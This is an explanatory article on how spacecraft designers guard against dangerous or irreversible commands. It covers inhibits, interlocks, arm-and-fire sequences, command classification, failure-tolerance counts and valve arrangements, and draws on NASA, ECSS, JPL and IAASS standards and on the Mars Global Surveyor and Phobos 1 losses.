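# Hazardous command interlocks and arm-and-fire protections on spacecraft

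## What makes a spacecraft command dangerous, and what stands in its way?

A spacecraft acts on commands, which are short coded messages that operators radio up from the ground or that a program stored on board issues at a set time. Most mistaken commands do little harm. If an operator switches on the wrong heater, another command can switch it off. But a few commands start something that no later command can reverse, so engineers add extra hardware, software and procedures to keep these actions from happening by mistake. The main safeguards of this kind are hazardous command interlocks and arm-and-fire protections.

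A hazardous command can injure people or destroy hardware if it takes effect at the wrong time. A critical command can permanently degrade or end the mission if the spacecraft executes it wrongly or in the wrong context. Many commands are both, and designers use finer categories than these two. The definition in NASA's *Hazardous Commands*, part of the agency's software engineering handbook, also includes commands that do no damage themselves but weaken a protection, such as one that removes a barrier in front of an explosive charge.

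The irreversible actions are physical. Explosive bolts hold a spacecraft to its rocket, and the separation command detonates them. Other small charges cut release cables or open valves that cannot close again. An engine burn uses propellant and changes the orbit, and correcting a bad burn takes a second one. A protective cover drifts away once ejected. Deployment opens solar panels, antennas and parachutes that technicians folded by hand before launch. Starting entry and landing is also irreversible, because before reaching the atmosphere a Mars lander discards the stage that carried it through space.

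The mission needs each of these commands, but only at the right moment. JPL (2025), the NASA laboratory in California that builds many of the agency's planetary probes, requires its designers to protect against incorrect commands and commands that are "correct but untimely". Its example is starting the landing routine while the craft is still in transit to Mars. Checking that command for transmission errors would not help, because every bit could be correct.

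### Why a mistake usually stands

On Earth a technician could refit the cover. People can reach only a few spacecraft, all in orbits close to Earth, so for the rest the only possible repairs are those that designers provided for in advance. The standard example is Galileo, a NASA probe to Jupiter. Its main antenna jammed as it opened, and engineers could not run the motors backwards to free it because the design did not allow it. JPL now requires reversible motors even where the mission only needs them to turn one way, but the firing of an explosive bolt cannot be reversed.

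Distance also prevents controllers from watching a spacecraft and stepping in when something goes wrong. JPL's *Perseverance Rover's Entry, Descent and Landing Profile* (2021) put the rover's February 2021 descent to Mars at about seven minutes and the signal's journey to Earth at more than 11, so the rover would be on the ground before the team heard that it had entered the atmosphere. If someone saw a fault in that first signal and replied instantly, the reply would reach Mars some 22 minutes after the event. In a NASA programme, landing engineer Al Chen compares this to driving a remote-control car with a 20-minute round-trip delay.

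The operator therefore decides in advance, by loading a sequence of commands for the onboard computer to run later. JPL makes stored sequences the primary way of commanding its spacecraft, and advises that a craft cruising between planets should be able to cope with at least two weeks without contact. Nearer Earth, operators can sometimes follow events live. NASA Goddard's *Rules for the Design, Development, Verification, and Operation of Flight Systems* (2025) calls for real-time or near real-time telemetry and command, where possible, during critical operations such as separation from the rocket, deployments and the first thruster firings. The rule makes allowance for planetary missions with a long signal delay, and for craft out of view of their communication relays.

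When something goes wrong, a spacecraft can enter safe mode, a stable configuration in which it stops its planned work and waits for instructions. Safe mode can help before damage occurs, but it cannot bring back a jettisoned cover or refill a tank. Protections against irreversible commands therefore have to act before the command is carried out, and many have to work without a person watching.

### The basic terms

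An inhibit is a physical or electrical break between an energy source and the function it would drive, such as the closed tap on a camping gas cylinder. NASA (2018), in a glossary of safety terms, gives two spacecraft examples: the relay between a battery and an initiator (the small electrically triggered charge that sets off an explosive device), and the latch valve between a pressurised propellant tank and a thruster. The same entry excludes software. A program that opens and closes the relay is a control, and engineers do not count controls as inhibits. NASA's guidance on hazardous commands uses the term more loosely, calling a block within a program a "software inhibit". Such a block may be well worth having, but it does not itself break the circuit.

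An interlock blocks an action until stated conditions hold, the way a microwave oven will not start with its door open. IAASS's *Commercial Human-Rated System Certification* (2018), a standard from the International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety, defines it similarly, as a feature that ensures the conditions for an event are met before the event can proceed. NASA's glossary instead defines an interlock as preventing the next operation when specific conditions are satisfied. For a microwave door, the two definitions have the same effect. They differ when the system is in a state that nobody foresaw, because an interlock that lists permitted states blocks the action, while one that lists forbidden states allows it.

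Arming a system makes an action possible without starting it. Firing, or executing, starts the action and works only if the system is armed. Pulling the pin on a fire extinguisher arms it, and squeezing the lever fires it, but squeezing does nothing while the pin is still in. Explosive devices on spacecraft often require more than two steps.

Failure tolerance is the number of failures or errors a system can suffer without the hazard occurring. If a gas stove has a second tap in series with the one on the cylinder, either tap can leak without gas reaching the room. This arrangement has a tolerance of one, since it takes two failures to cause harm. IAASS counts a tolerance of two as meaning that at least three things have to go wrong.

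A must-work function, such as a car's brakes, is dangerous when it fails to operate, while a must-not-work function is dangerous when it happens unintentionally, as when the bonnet flies open on a motorway. Some functions are both, including inflating an airbag and deploying a solar array. NASA's *Software Safety Analysis*, another part of the handbook, treats failure to deploy a solar array and inadvertent deployment as separate hazards. IAASS adds that a function can change from one kind to the other between flight phases.

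Most of the difficulty in the subject arises because each barrier against an unwanted action can also fail and block that action when the mission needs it. NASA's guide to software safety analysis explains this in terms of logic. If any one of several conditions can trigger a response (an OR), the risk is to must-not-work functions, since each condition is another way to trigger them by mistake. If several conditions must all be true (an AND), the risk is to must-work functions, since one bad sensor can block them.

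### From the console to the device

NASA's guide also gives the example of a capsule that opens its parachutes with explosive charges. Suppose an operator has to fire the charge for the drogue, the small parachute that comes out first.

The command starts in ground software, which normally draws on a database of every command the spacecraft accepts. Some barriers can be built into this software. *Command Errors*, a guide to mistakes in spacecraft commanding, recommends accurate, low-effort checks on every command file as early as feasible: whether the command exists, whether it has the right number of arguments, and whether each argument is of the right type and within range. The console can also prompt the operator to confirm a hazardous command. In the version NASA describes, the prompt preselects Cancel and puts the OK button somewhere other than the original send button, so an accidental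 double click sends nothing. For the parachutes, the designers left the arm and fire commands out of the ground database, so anyone who wants to send them by hand has to enter the raw command in a protected window.

The next stage is the radio link, which carries commands in blocks called frames. Noise can damage a frame, so each carries extra bits that let the receiving equipment detect errors. JPL requires that fewer than one uplinked frame in a thousand arrive with an error, and fewer than one in a billion with an undetected error. This stage is also the natural place for authentication, a cryptographic check that the message came from an authorized sender.

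TU Delft's *Command & Data Handling* describes a layout for larger spacecraft in which a radio receiver passes the signal to a command decoder. The decoder forwards ordinary commands to the onboard computer, whose software interprets and executes them. In emergencies, the decoder can also send pulses or tones over simple electrical links straight to the subsystems, but only for a limited set of critical functions, such as switching a unit on or off. These commands bypass the onboard computer, so a barrier that exists only in the flight software cannot stop them.

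The drogue command goes by the ordinary route to the flight software, which can test the spacecraft's state before acting. This test is called a prerequisite check. NASA's examples of what to check include mode, configuration, sequence and parameter ranges. If a condition fails, the software should reject the command and alert whoever sent it.

Three switches, called inhibits, separate the battery from the parachute's initiator. The first supplies power to the whole bank of explosive circuits, and the flight software closes it only during prelaunch checkout, ascent, or entry and landing. The second is a transistor on the high side of the firing circuit. The arm command closes it, and the circuit begins to charge. The third is a transistor on the low side. The fire command closes it, and the stored energy flows into the initiator. The software accepts the fire command only within five seconds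 after the arm command.

A safe-and-arm device can add another barrier after the electronics, in the explosive device itself, by mechanically interrupting the path of the explosion. People working near hardware on the ground also use simpler protections. For a launch-site test of a solar array's deployment motors, NASA's guide describes restraint pins that hold the array and an exclusion zone that keeps staff away.

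### Four causes of an unwanted action

Most lists of causes put human error first. NASA's glossary defines it to include both unintended actions and failures to perform a prescribed step accurately, in order and on time. IAASS counts only slips, such as a wrong keystroke, a step out of sequence or a switch thrown by accident. That narrower definition leaves out an operator who deliberately sends the wrong command, believing it is right. A confirmation prompt won't stop that operator, who will simply confirm, but removing dangerous options can help. NASA lost the Mars Global Surveyor orbiter in 2006 because of a commanding error, and JPL cites that loss as the reason for keeping operators from writing directly to memory locations in normal use.

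A hardware fault can set off a hazardous function without any command, for example when a transistor fails in the closed position or a wire shorts against its neighbour. Such a fault can go unnoticed while a second barrier still blocks the circuit. JPL warns that if a fire circuit has already failed, the explosive may go off when the operator gives the earlier "enable" command, which on its own should do nothing. Electronics can also malfunction as they power up, which is how the WIRE telescope lost its cover too early in 1999.

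Software faults include both errors in a program and correct programs that run at the wrong time. NASA's guide dwells on the second kind, noting that software can bundle many commands into one stored sequence, so that a single action removes every inhibit. Forbidding such sequences is often impractical, because they also let operators recover quickly and avoid sending many commands by hand. The guide instead recommends looking for them everywhere (in fault responses, test scripts, ground scripts and mode changes) and guarding their triggers. In its solar array example, a sequence that closes both switches starts 30 seconds after at least two of three sensors detect that the rocket's nose fairing has separated. Even then, the power unit does not act unless the vehicle is in the right state. More generally, NASA forbids designs in which a single software event or action can initiate an identified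 hazard.

The last cause is a hostile command, which someone without authority sends on purpose. It is easy to overlook in the safety literature. NASA's guidance attributes the higher chance of an undesired response on longer command paths to noise, link outages, equipment malfunctions and human error, but does not list attackers. A competent attacker sends a well-formed message, possibly when the spacecraft is ready to act on it, so protections built against accidents may all let it pass.

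NASA's *Software Safety-Critical Requirements* explicitly matches some protections to causes: multiple independent actions for operator mistakes, memory protection for radiation and uplink errors, and prerequisite checks for commands in the wrong order or mode. The table extends this matching along the whole path.

| Protection | What it is good against | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation prompt at the console | Operator slips | A mistaken decision; anything an automatic sequence issues |
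| Format and range checks before uplink | Typing errors, missing or impossible values | A valid command at the wrong time |
| Error detection on the radio link | Noise and faulty transmission equipment | A command that was wrong before it left |
| Authentication | Hostile commands | Mistakes by people who hold the key |
| Memory checks on board | Bits that radiation flips, corrupted uploads | Faulty logic that engineers loaded intact |
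| Prerequisite check | Wrong order or mode, from a person or a program | An unwanted command that arrives in a permitted state |
| Independent inhibits | One failed switch or one wrong command | A script or an event that removes them all |

An operator error can also coincide with a system failure. NASA's *Operator Action With Single System Failure* sets out a rule that crewed systems must tolerate an inadvertent operator action even when another part has already failed. "Operator" includes control centre staff as well as the crew. Part of the reasoning is that a failure adds stress and work, which makes operators more likely to make a mistake when the system may have one fewer barrier against it.

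## How do designers sort commands by consequence?

Designers put barriers in front of only some commands, because a barrier can block a command when the mission needs it. They choose which commands to protect by first assessing how much harm each one could do. Standards bodies and space agencies have published several schemes for this assessment, which differ mainly in what counts as harm.

### Harm to the mission

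The European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS) writes common standards for the European Space Agency, national agencies and industry. Its scheme for uncrewed spacecraft first classifies functions, then classifies commands by the functions they activate. ECSS's *Space segment operability* (2025) defines a critical command as one that activates a mission-critical function, meaning a function whose mistaken use can permanently degrade the mission. A locally-critical function can also cause damage, even permanently, but only to the functions around it, such as those of a single instrument.

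Sorting commands by the function they trigger gives every route to that function the same class. The same valve may open in response to a command from the ground, an entry in a stored schedule or a pulse that bypasses the flight software. ECSS requires alternative routes like these for mission-critical commands, so that the function remains available if one route fails. If designers instead classified each command by its usual purpose, they might overlook a rarely used route.

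ECSS counts degradation as permanent only if neither the normal equipment nor any backup can do the job for the rest of the mission. Suppose a command could burn out one of an orbiter's two transmitters. While the other transmitter works, the degradation is not permanent, so the command is strictly not critical under this definition. After one transmitter has failed, the same command sent to the remaining one would end the mission. A project that classifies its commands before launch will miss this change unless it reviews the list after each failure.

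Some functions also fit neither class. A command that puts the spacecraft into safe mode can stop all science for a week. The harm is temporary, so the function is not mission-critical, but the harm affects the whole spacecraft, so the function is not locally-critical either. ECSS calls this kind of harm "temporary mission degradation" but has no class of function for it.

JPL sorts by the kind of harm instead of the amount. It requires protection against four sorts of correct but untimely command:

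- commands that put the spacecraft's health or safety at risk
- commands that start an irreversible change of state
- commands that could use up enough of a consumable, such as propellant, to threaten the planned mission
- commands that jeopardise the ability to command the spacecraft at all.

JPL's four categories overlap, and a badly timed engine burn fits at least three of them. The overlap does little harm in a checklist, where the aim is to miss nothing. JPL does not rank the categories, but it applies its rule about two independent commands only to activities with irreversible consequences.

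Loss of commandability is probably the easiest of the four to overlook. Switching off a radio receiver breaks nothing and uses no propellant, and in a laboratory a technician can switch it on again. In flight, the spacecraft may be unable to receive the command to switch it back on. ECSS rules forbid any command that would permanently end the spacecraft's ability to receive and process others, so designers can't simply add protection to such a command. They have to remove it or build in a way to restore commanding.

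### Harm to people

A mission can fail without hurting anyone, and a spacecraft can injure a technician and then fly perfectly. In its safety standard, ECSS (2017) therefore lists the two kinds of consequence in separate columns, with four levels of severity:

| Severity | Effect on the mission | Effect on people, property and environment |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Only for analysis below system level: a failure that spreads | Death, or life-threatening or permanently disabling injury; loss of the system, a connected crewed craft or launch facilities; severe environmental damage |
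| Critical | Loss of the mission | Temporarily disabling injury; major damage to a connected craft, ground facilities, property or the environment |
| Major | Major degradation | No entry |
| Minor or negligible | Minor degradation or any other effect | No entry |

The total loss of an uncrewed mission thus has the same severity level as a broken arm that heals, although the two are not equally important. ECSS's *Safety* (2009), an earlier edition of the standard, prioritizes human life first, then the environment, then property, and then the spacecraft and its launcher. NASA's safety rules for payloads on crewed spacecraft also call the two most serious hazard levels catastrophic and critical. The levels determine how many independent inhibits a function needs.

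The word "critical" has two meanings here. A critical command activates a mission-critical function, while a critical hazard is one level below the most severe. A critical command can therefore pose no hazard to people.

Designers place a function on the safety scale according to the worst hazardous event it could cause. ECSS includes events that follow when the function runs late, out of sequence or inadvertently, or does not run at all. Designers must ignore any provisions that would compensate for the failure. Under the 2009 edition of ECSS, for example, they could not lower the severity on the grounds that the crew had a warning device or a means of escape. Without this rule, designers might label a function "minor" because it had three barriers, and a later designer might then cite the label as a reason to remove them.

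Some failures could fit more than one severity level. An orbiter's explosion is a loss of mission, which is critical, and arguably also a loss of system, which is catastrophic. The 2009 edition assigns the higher severity in such cases, and ECSS requires the customer and supplier to agree on what the criteria mean.

### Ten commands for an imaginary orbiter

Consider an uncrewed orbiter on its way to Mars. It has toxic propellant, solar panels with explosive release devices, two radio receivers, a small secondary instrument and a main telescope whose cover it can eject only once. Applying both scales to ten of its commands gives roughly this result:

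| Command | Harm to people | Harm to the mission | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take a picture | None | None | It wastes a little power and storage |
| Switch off the secondary instrument's heater | None | Locally-critical | Cold could ruin that instrument, but nothing else |
| Enter safe mode | None | Temporary in cruise, mission-critical on arrival | Science can resume later, but the craft gets one chance to enter orbit |
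| Eject the telescope cover | None | Mission-critical | Nobody can refit it, and sunlight could ruin the main telescope |
| Release the solar panels | Critical before launch | Mission-critical | A panel could strike a technician, or jam inside the rocket's nose |
| Open the propellant isolation valve | Catastrophic before launch | Mission-critical | It removes a barrier between the tank and the engine |
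| Start an engine burn | Catastrophic before launch | Mission-critical | It could kill people on the ground; in flight it wastes propellant and spoils the trajectory |
| Switch off both receivers | None | Mission-critical | No later command could get in |
| Vent the remaining propellant | Catastrophic before launch | Mission-critical until retirement | The craft cannot manoeuvre afterwards |
| Write a value to a memory address | Depends on the address | Depends on the address | It could have the effect of almost any other command |

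The isolation valve ranks high on both scales even though opening it releases nothing while the engine's own valves stay shut. Those valves are a compensating provision, and designers have to classify the function as if they were absent. The command to open the isolation valve is also hazardous under the definition in the 2009 ECSS edition, which, like NASA's, covers commands that remove a protection.

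Most of the danger to people ends at launch, because nobody is near the spacecraft afterwards. Some commands can still be safety hazards, though, because ECSS also counts environmental damage in Earth orbit, on the Moon and on other planets. For example, a burn that sent a contaminated orbiter crashing into Mars could qualify.

### A command whose class changes with mission phase

ECSS requires each command to keep the same action for the whole mission. The command to start an engine burn always opens the same valves, but its consequences depend on the mission phase. On the launch pad, it could kill someone. During cruise, a burn at the wrong time could leave too little propellant to enter orbit. On arrival, the danger is that the engine does not fire and the spacecraft flies past the planet. At the end of the mission, operators may want to burn off the remaining propellant so that the tanks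 cannot burst.

One solution is to give the function a single label based on its worst phase. The definition of a mission-critical function already does this, since a function qualifies if it can do permanent harm in even one context. A single label is simple and cautious, but operators also use the engine for small, routine corrections, and they may stop reading a warning they have to confirm every time.

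The other solution is to let a command's class depend on the spacecraft's current mode. JPL suggests requiring an enable command immediately before any command that the current mode normally prohibits. ECSS similarly requires the spacecraft to block mode changes that its designers have forbidden. The ground must still be able to force these changes in exceptional circumstances, such as permanently shutting down the spacecraft, but doing so voids the safety requirements. This approach spares operators unnecessary steps, but it fails if the spacecraft is in the wrong mode or if designers misjudged what the mode should permit.

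Sorting commands by both worst phase and mode works better than using either alone. Nobody can add a valve or a relay after launch, so designers have to choose the physical barriers based on the worst phase. The number of steps an operator has to complete on a given day can then depend on the mode.

### A routine command that ends a mission

Both solutions assume that designers know what a command will do. After ten years of operation, NASA's Mars Global Surveyor lost contact with Earth in November 2006 because of an attempt to tidy up its memory. *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007), the preliminary report of a NASA internal review board, describes the sequence of events.

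The orbiter had two redundant control systems, which were supposed to hold identical settings. One setting gave the pointing direction of the main antenna in contingency mode, the configuration the spacecraft entered after a fault. Operators had to update this setting from time to time, and in September 2005 they updated the two systems at different times and typed the value with slightly different precision. The difference was too small to matter, but the team noticed it in a later memory readout and decided to make the copies match. In June 2006 they sent the correction to the wrong memory addresses. It overwrote two unrelated settings, which disabled the limits on the movement of the solar arrays and corrupted the direction of the antenna in contingency mode.

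The damage stayed hidden for five months. On 2 November, a command to turn the solar arrays away from the Sun drove one of them against its mechanical stop. The fault protection registered a stuck joint and put the spacecraft into contingency mode, in an orientation that exposed a battery to direct sunlight. The battery overheated. The power software treated the heat as a sign of overcharging and stopped charging it, and the remaining battery could not power the spacecraft alone. Both batteries were probably flat within 12 hours.

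During a 13-minute contact, controllers received alarms about the array, but the telemetry showed no sign of immediate danger. By the next contact, about two hours later, they had lost the normal signal because the other corrupted setting had pointed the antenna away from Earth.

The board found that the team had followed its procedures, but that the procedures were inadequate to catch the errors. It also criticised the fault protection for choosing an orientation that was unsafe for the battery. The June command had a harmless purpose, correcting a difference that had no practical effect, but it belonged in the highest class because a general memory write can alter any setting at the address it names. The November command was also routine, and became dangerous only because the June command had removed the limits that protected the arrays.

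Under JPL's rule against routine memory writes, designers must provide software functions that carry out each command, including commands that only change a setting. To change the antenna direction, an operator names that setting and supplies an angle, and the software finds the memory address. The operator can still supply a bad angle, but cannot disable the solar array limits by mistyping an address. Under a similar ECSS rule, operators change settings with a dedicated command rather than a general memory load. Dedicated commands are also easier to classify, because designers can assess what each one does before anyone sends it.

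JPL still allows direct memory commands for diagnosis and contingencies, which is reasonable because operators sometimes need to repair a fault that no designer foresaw. But this exception could also allow the same mistake to happen again. The fatal upload was a repair to mismatched memory, and a team today might well treat such a repair as a contingency. Any memory write that remains available should therefore be classified by the worst consequence it could have.

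Translating commands in software has its own risks, as the Soviet probe Phobos 1 showed. According to NASA's *Beyond Earth* (2018), a history of deep space missions, controllers meant to switch on a gamma-ray instrument on 29 August 1988 but sent an erroneous command that turned off the system keeping the probe stable and correctly oriented. Its solar panels turned away from the Sun, and the probe was silent at the next scheduled contact on 2 September.

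Accounts of the error differ. The earliest comes from Roald Sagdeev, who directed the Soviet institute for space research, in a news agency story that RISKS Digest (1988) reprinted that September. In his account, control of the probe had just moved from Crimea to a new centre near Moscow, where controllers had to prepare a message of 20 to 30 pages. One of them left out a letter, and a computer fault let the mistake through. The history of deep space missions gives a programming error as the cause and does not mention a missing letter. Both accounts could be true if the spectrometer command was part of the long message Sagdeev described, but neither establishes that it was.

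Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, quoted the journal *Science* as reporting that the missing letter made the code start a test sequence intended only for checking the spacecraft on the ground. The sequence was still on board in read-only memory. *Science* called this "malignant bad luck", but Norman objected that it was bad design. He argued that engineers should plan for human slips as they do for radio noise, which they expect and use codes to detect. For example, designers can choose command codes so that dropping a letter always produces an invalid command. The Space Review also attributes the loss partly to missing safeguards in the flight operating system.

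If the *Science* account is right, Phobos 1 combined both hard cases. Switching off attitude control was routine during ground tests but fatal in flight, and the controller did not intend to do it. A designer who listed only the commands that operators planned to send during the Mars mission would have missed the test sequence. The European scheme starts with a list of every function stored on board, which would have included it.

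## How many independent barriers does a catastrophic action need?

The number of inhibits a function needs depends on the worst hazard it could cause. A catastrophic hazard usually requires three and a critical one two. These numbers follow from the required failure tolerance. Each failure can remove one inhibit, so a function that has to stay off through two failures needs a third inhibit that still works. In general, tolerating n failures takes n + 1 inhibits.

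An annex to NASA's safety standard for payloads on uncrewed rockets sets the number of inhibits by the severity of the hazard. Where the result could be catastrophic, the annex requires "no less than three inhibits (dual failure tolerant)". A critical hazard requires at least two inhibits, which tolerate one failure, and a marginal hazard requires one, which tolerates none. These defaults apply to systems that have no specific rules elsewhere in the annex.

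ECSS and IAASS set the same minimum of two and three inhibits against inadvertent operation, though neither has a class that needs only one. Both also count operator errors as failures, so a stuck relay combined with a mistaken command must still leave a barrier against a catastrophic event. Because the required number of inhibits depends on the severity category, projects can argue over which category applies. NASA revised its standard partly to define these categories more clearly, according to *Updates to Payload Safety Policies Support New and Existing Programs* (NASA, 2022).

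### What counts towards the number

Under NASA's annex, only electrical or mechanical hardware counts as an inhibit. An operator's console switch, like software, counts as a control. The controls must also be independent of one another. If three relays all closed on the same command, a single wrong command would remove all three barriers. IAASS guards against this by requiring a unique command message for each inhibit.

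IAASS makes one exception to the rule that controls do not count as inhibits. In a liquid-propellant engine, the valves physically block the flow, and the electrical switches that operate them are strictly speaking controls. IAASS counts these switches as inhibits anyway and requires at least three of them, in addition to the valves, while the vehicle is close enough to its rocket to damage it.

The sources disagree about whether software can count as a barrier. IAASS states that inhibits may be "mechanical, electrical, software, etc.", so a designer could cite it to count a software block. NASA's annex rules this out and treats software only as something that can fail: "No single or double software failure/output shall cause a catastrophic accident." NASA's position is safer to design to, because one program fault can defeat several software blocks at once.

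Software can, however, count towards failure tolerance in the broader sense, which includes keeping a must-work function going. According to *HR-31*, a page on crewed spacecraft in NASA's software handbook, a system can meet the requirement if different software takes over the critical functions when the main program fails, or if the failed program finishes restarting before the failure causes a catastrophe.

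### Monitoring and overriding

An inhibit in the design may have failed unnoticed, for example because a relay has welded shut. For catastrophic functions, ECSS and IAASS therefore require the system to report the status of at least two inhibits. If the system shows both in place, the function can tolerate one more failure even if the third inhibit has already failed. IAASS gives the example of a vehicle that an aircraft carries aloft with two of its three inhibits monitored. If one of those two is lost, the flight rules may require the crew to end the flight early.

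IAASS requires designers to limit the current in monitoring circuits, or take an equivalent measure, so that a fault there cannot set off the hazardous function. It also recommends that the indicator change state when the monitor fails, because otherwise a failed sensor could look like a working barrier, and that the monitor measure the device as directly as possible. For example, a sensor on a valve is better evidence that the valve is closed than a record that the computer sent a "close" command.

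Not every inhibit needs live monitoring. IAASS normally doesn't require it for critical functions. It also waives monitoring for a catastrophic function if a fourth inhibit cuts off power upstream of the other three and their control circuits are disabled. NASA's annex lets a project verify an inhibit after installation, or test it beforehand and then follow written procedures to protect it. NASA's *NHB 1700.7 A* (1980), the safety policy for Space Shuttle payloads, had already relaxed the requirements for monitoring inhibits.

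Operators must remove every inhibit before a function can work, so removing one at the planned time is normal operation. An override defeats a protection that should still be blocking the function. IAASS forbids overriding inhibits but also requires at least two independent operator actions for overrides. The second rule is among the requirements for hazardous commands, so it probably applies to checks in the computer system and not to physical inhibits, but IAASS does not state this explicitly.

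NASA's annex allows people to override some interlocks during testing and maintenance. The design must prevent accidental overrides, and a computer may not control these interlocks on its own unless the timing demands it. The console must show which interlocks are overridden, and operators must see positive confirmation that each one has been restored before the system returns to service.

### Three valves in series

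IAASS treats an engine that fires too early, such as the one on the imaginary Mars orbiter, as a catastrophic hazard. It requires at least three mechanically independent valves, or similar devices, in series between the tank and the engine. An engine that burns fuel with a separate oxidizer needs three on the fuel side and three on the oxidizer side. One valve must isolate the tank from the rest of the plumbing, and at least one must close by itself when its opening signal disappears. The wiring must also prevent the failure of one electrical inhibit from opening more than one valve.

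Suppose an engine has three propellant valves in series, which fail independently. Each has a probability p of letting propellant through when it should be shut, and a probability q of staying shut when it should open. For illustration, let both be 1 in 1,000. The probability that all three valves let propellant through by mistake is p³, or one in a billion. But the engine fails to fire on command if any valve stays shut, which has a probability of 1 − (1 − q)³, or about 3 in 1,000. This is about three times as high as with a single valve.

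Designers can recover the lost reliability by adding a second string of three valves in parallel. The engine then fails to fire only if both strings are blocked, which has a probability of about 0.003², or 9 in a million. The second path makes unwanted flow about twice as likely, but it is still very unlikely.

| Arrangement | Valves | Unwanted flow | Failure to fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| One valve | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
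| Two in series | 2 | 1 in a million | 2 in 1,000 |
| Three in series | 3 | 1 in a billion | 3 in 1,000 |
| Two parallel strings of three | 6 | 2 in a billion | 9 in a million |
| Three parallel strings of three | 9 | 3 in a billion | 27 in a billion |

The same six valves can instead form three pairs, with the two valves of each pair in parallel and the pairs in series. A valve stuck closed then blocks only half of one pair rather than a whole string, so the chance of failing to fire drops from 9 to 3 in a million. But propellant has more ways to leak through, so the chance of unwanted flow rises from 2 to 8 in a billion.

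A literal reading of the rules can lead to nine valves on one engine, arranged as three parallel strings of three valves in series. IAASS requires two-failure tolerance for any function whose loss or unwanted operation would be catastrophic. If a crew would die without the engine, two strings are not enough, because one valve stuck closed in each would block both. In practice, a second engine can often supply the missing tolerance, and it also protects against failures other than stuck valves.

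The figures for unwanted flow are less trustworthy than those for failure to fire, because multiplying three small probabilities is valid only if nothing can open all the valves together. Even a one-in-a-million chance of such a common-cause failure would be a thousand times the calculated risk. ECSS therefore counts multiple failures from a common cause as a single failure.

### Why the crewed minimum is only one

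NASA's human-rating standard for crewed spacecraft looks weaker than its rule for payloads. The standard requires a spacecraft to tolerate at least one failure without a catastrophic event, and an analysis of the particular design determines whether it must tolerate more. NASA's *Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards* (2024) sets the same minimum for missions beyond Earth orbit.

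The difference makes more sense given what each rule covers. The payload rule counts inhibits, and adding another switch to a circuit usually takes few resources. The crewed rule also covers functions the crew needs to survive, where one more level of tolerance may mean carrying another complete system. NASA points out that mass, volume, schedule and cost always limit a design, and that the complexity and resources extra tolerance requires can make the whole spacecraft less safe. For example, the mass of a third backup computer might have gone towards a larger oxygen reserve. IAASS still keeps the fixed requirement of two for crewed vehicles, but allows exceptions case by case.

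Analysts look for where a backup would most reduce the risk to the crew. NASA counts failure tolerance across the whole system, so the backup need not be a copy of what it replaces. For example, if the main attitude control of a Russian Soyuz capsule fails during re-entry, the capsule can switch to a simpler ballistic descent.

NASA does not count emergency equipment as a barrier because it cannot reliably prevent the catastrophic event. A fire can overwhelm an extinguisher, and an escape system that pulls the crew away from an exploding rocket does not prevent the explosion. But ending a mission early with the ordinary systems may count, because it can bring the crew home before a catastrophe occurs.

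Some parts cannot have a backup. A crew cabin has only one pressure hull, and a tank that bursts may destroy the spare beside it. NASA exempts primary structure, pressure vessel walls and pressurised lines from failure tolerance, as long as engineers control the danger through approved standards and margins. ECSS and IAASS call this approach "design for minimum risk". One example of a margin is a safety factor of 1.4, which means the part can carry 1.4 times the greatest load engineers expect.

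Design for minimum risk suits a tank wall because engineers can calculate the stress on the metal and test samples until they break. Software has no comparable safety margin. NASA does not accept this approach for controlling software hazards, although good design can support a request for a waiver.

Other exemptions need the agreement of NASA's independent technical authorities and the director of Johnson Space Center, who accepts the risk on the crew's behalf. NASA lists the information these reviewers should typically see, including how long the crew would be exposed to the hazard, how quickly a failure would cause harm, and how the hardware has performed on earlier flights.

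### Fixed counts or calculated risk

A reviewer can check a count of inhibits from a drawing before anyone has data on how often the parts fail. A count is also hard to argue against. *Failure-Tolerant Avionics for Crewed Space Systems* (Hodson, Loveless and colleagues, 2024) explains that failure tolerance requirements stop designers from claiming that a component is so reliable it cannot fail.

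Very low failure rates are difficult to prove by testing alone. To show with 95% confidence that a part fails less than once in 10,000 uses, engineers need about 30,000 uses in a row without a failure. An explosive valve works only once, so they would have to fire about 30,000 valves.

The argument against fixed counts is that they treat all barriers as equal. Two independent valves that each leak once in 10,000 missions would both leak once in 100 million. Three independent valves that each leak once in 100 missions would all leak once in a million. The two-valve design is a hundred times safer, and probably more likely to work when needed because it has fewer valves that can stick, but only the three-valve design meets the rule for catastrophic hazards. Fixed counts also don't account for how long barriers must hold, so three inhibits that must hold for ten minutes count the same as three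 that must hold for ten years.

Risk-based methods account for these differences by estimating the probability of losing the crew or the mission, then spending effort where it lowers that probability most. However, NASA and IAASS both warn that a calculated probability cannot by itself show that a system is safe, because it rests on assumptions. IAASS's 2018 standard lists the maximum acceptable probability of a catastrophic event for the people on board as "TBD" (to be determined).

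ECSS uses probabilities to rank risks and to help decide what to do when a design breaks a rule. It does not allow a low probability to reduce a function's criticality, and it prohibits using estimated software failure rates to decide how critical the software is.

Counting also takes judgement, starting with what qualifies as a single failure. Hodson and colleagues object to designers who define a "component" as one chip when a fault could disable the whole box that contains it. They also warn that a computer system designed to tolerate one failure must still cope with a brief radiation upset after that failure, since radiation is a normal part of the environment. They find that some designers consider only units that stop producing output and overlook the more dangerous ones that switch something on without a command.

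Hodson and colleagues treat a fixed count of inhibits and a probability target as complementary, and the target can demand more barriers than the count. That seems right, although the balance should depend on the function. While people are working near a fuelled spacecraft, the fixed count is the better primary rule, because an extra switch takes few resources and good failure data may not exist. For an engine or life-support system that a crew depends on, each extra layer takes mass from something else, so designers need the probability calculation to decide where to exceed the minimum.

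## What keeps an explosive device from firing by accident?

An inhibit keeps a battery from firing an explosive device, but other sources of energy can also fire it. People build up static charge as they move, and radio waves drive small currents through exposed wires. This energy can reach the device without passing through the switches that designers counted as inhibits, so protection starts with an initiator that should not react to small amounts of energy from any source.

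### The initiator and its two thresholds

Many NASA spacecraft use the NASA Standard Initiator (NSI), a small metal plug with two electrical pins joined inside by a thin wire called the bridgewire. According to EBAD, which makes initiators of this kind, a current heats the bridgewire, which ignites the explosive powder around it. The flame and hot gas can then drive a cutter, open a valve or light a larger charge. The design comes from the Apollo programme. The first Apollo initiator had two bridgewires and turned out to have problems with electrical sensitivity, so NASA qualified a version with one bridgewire in 1966 and later made it the standard.

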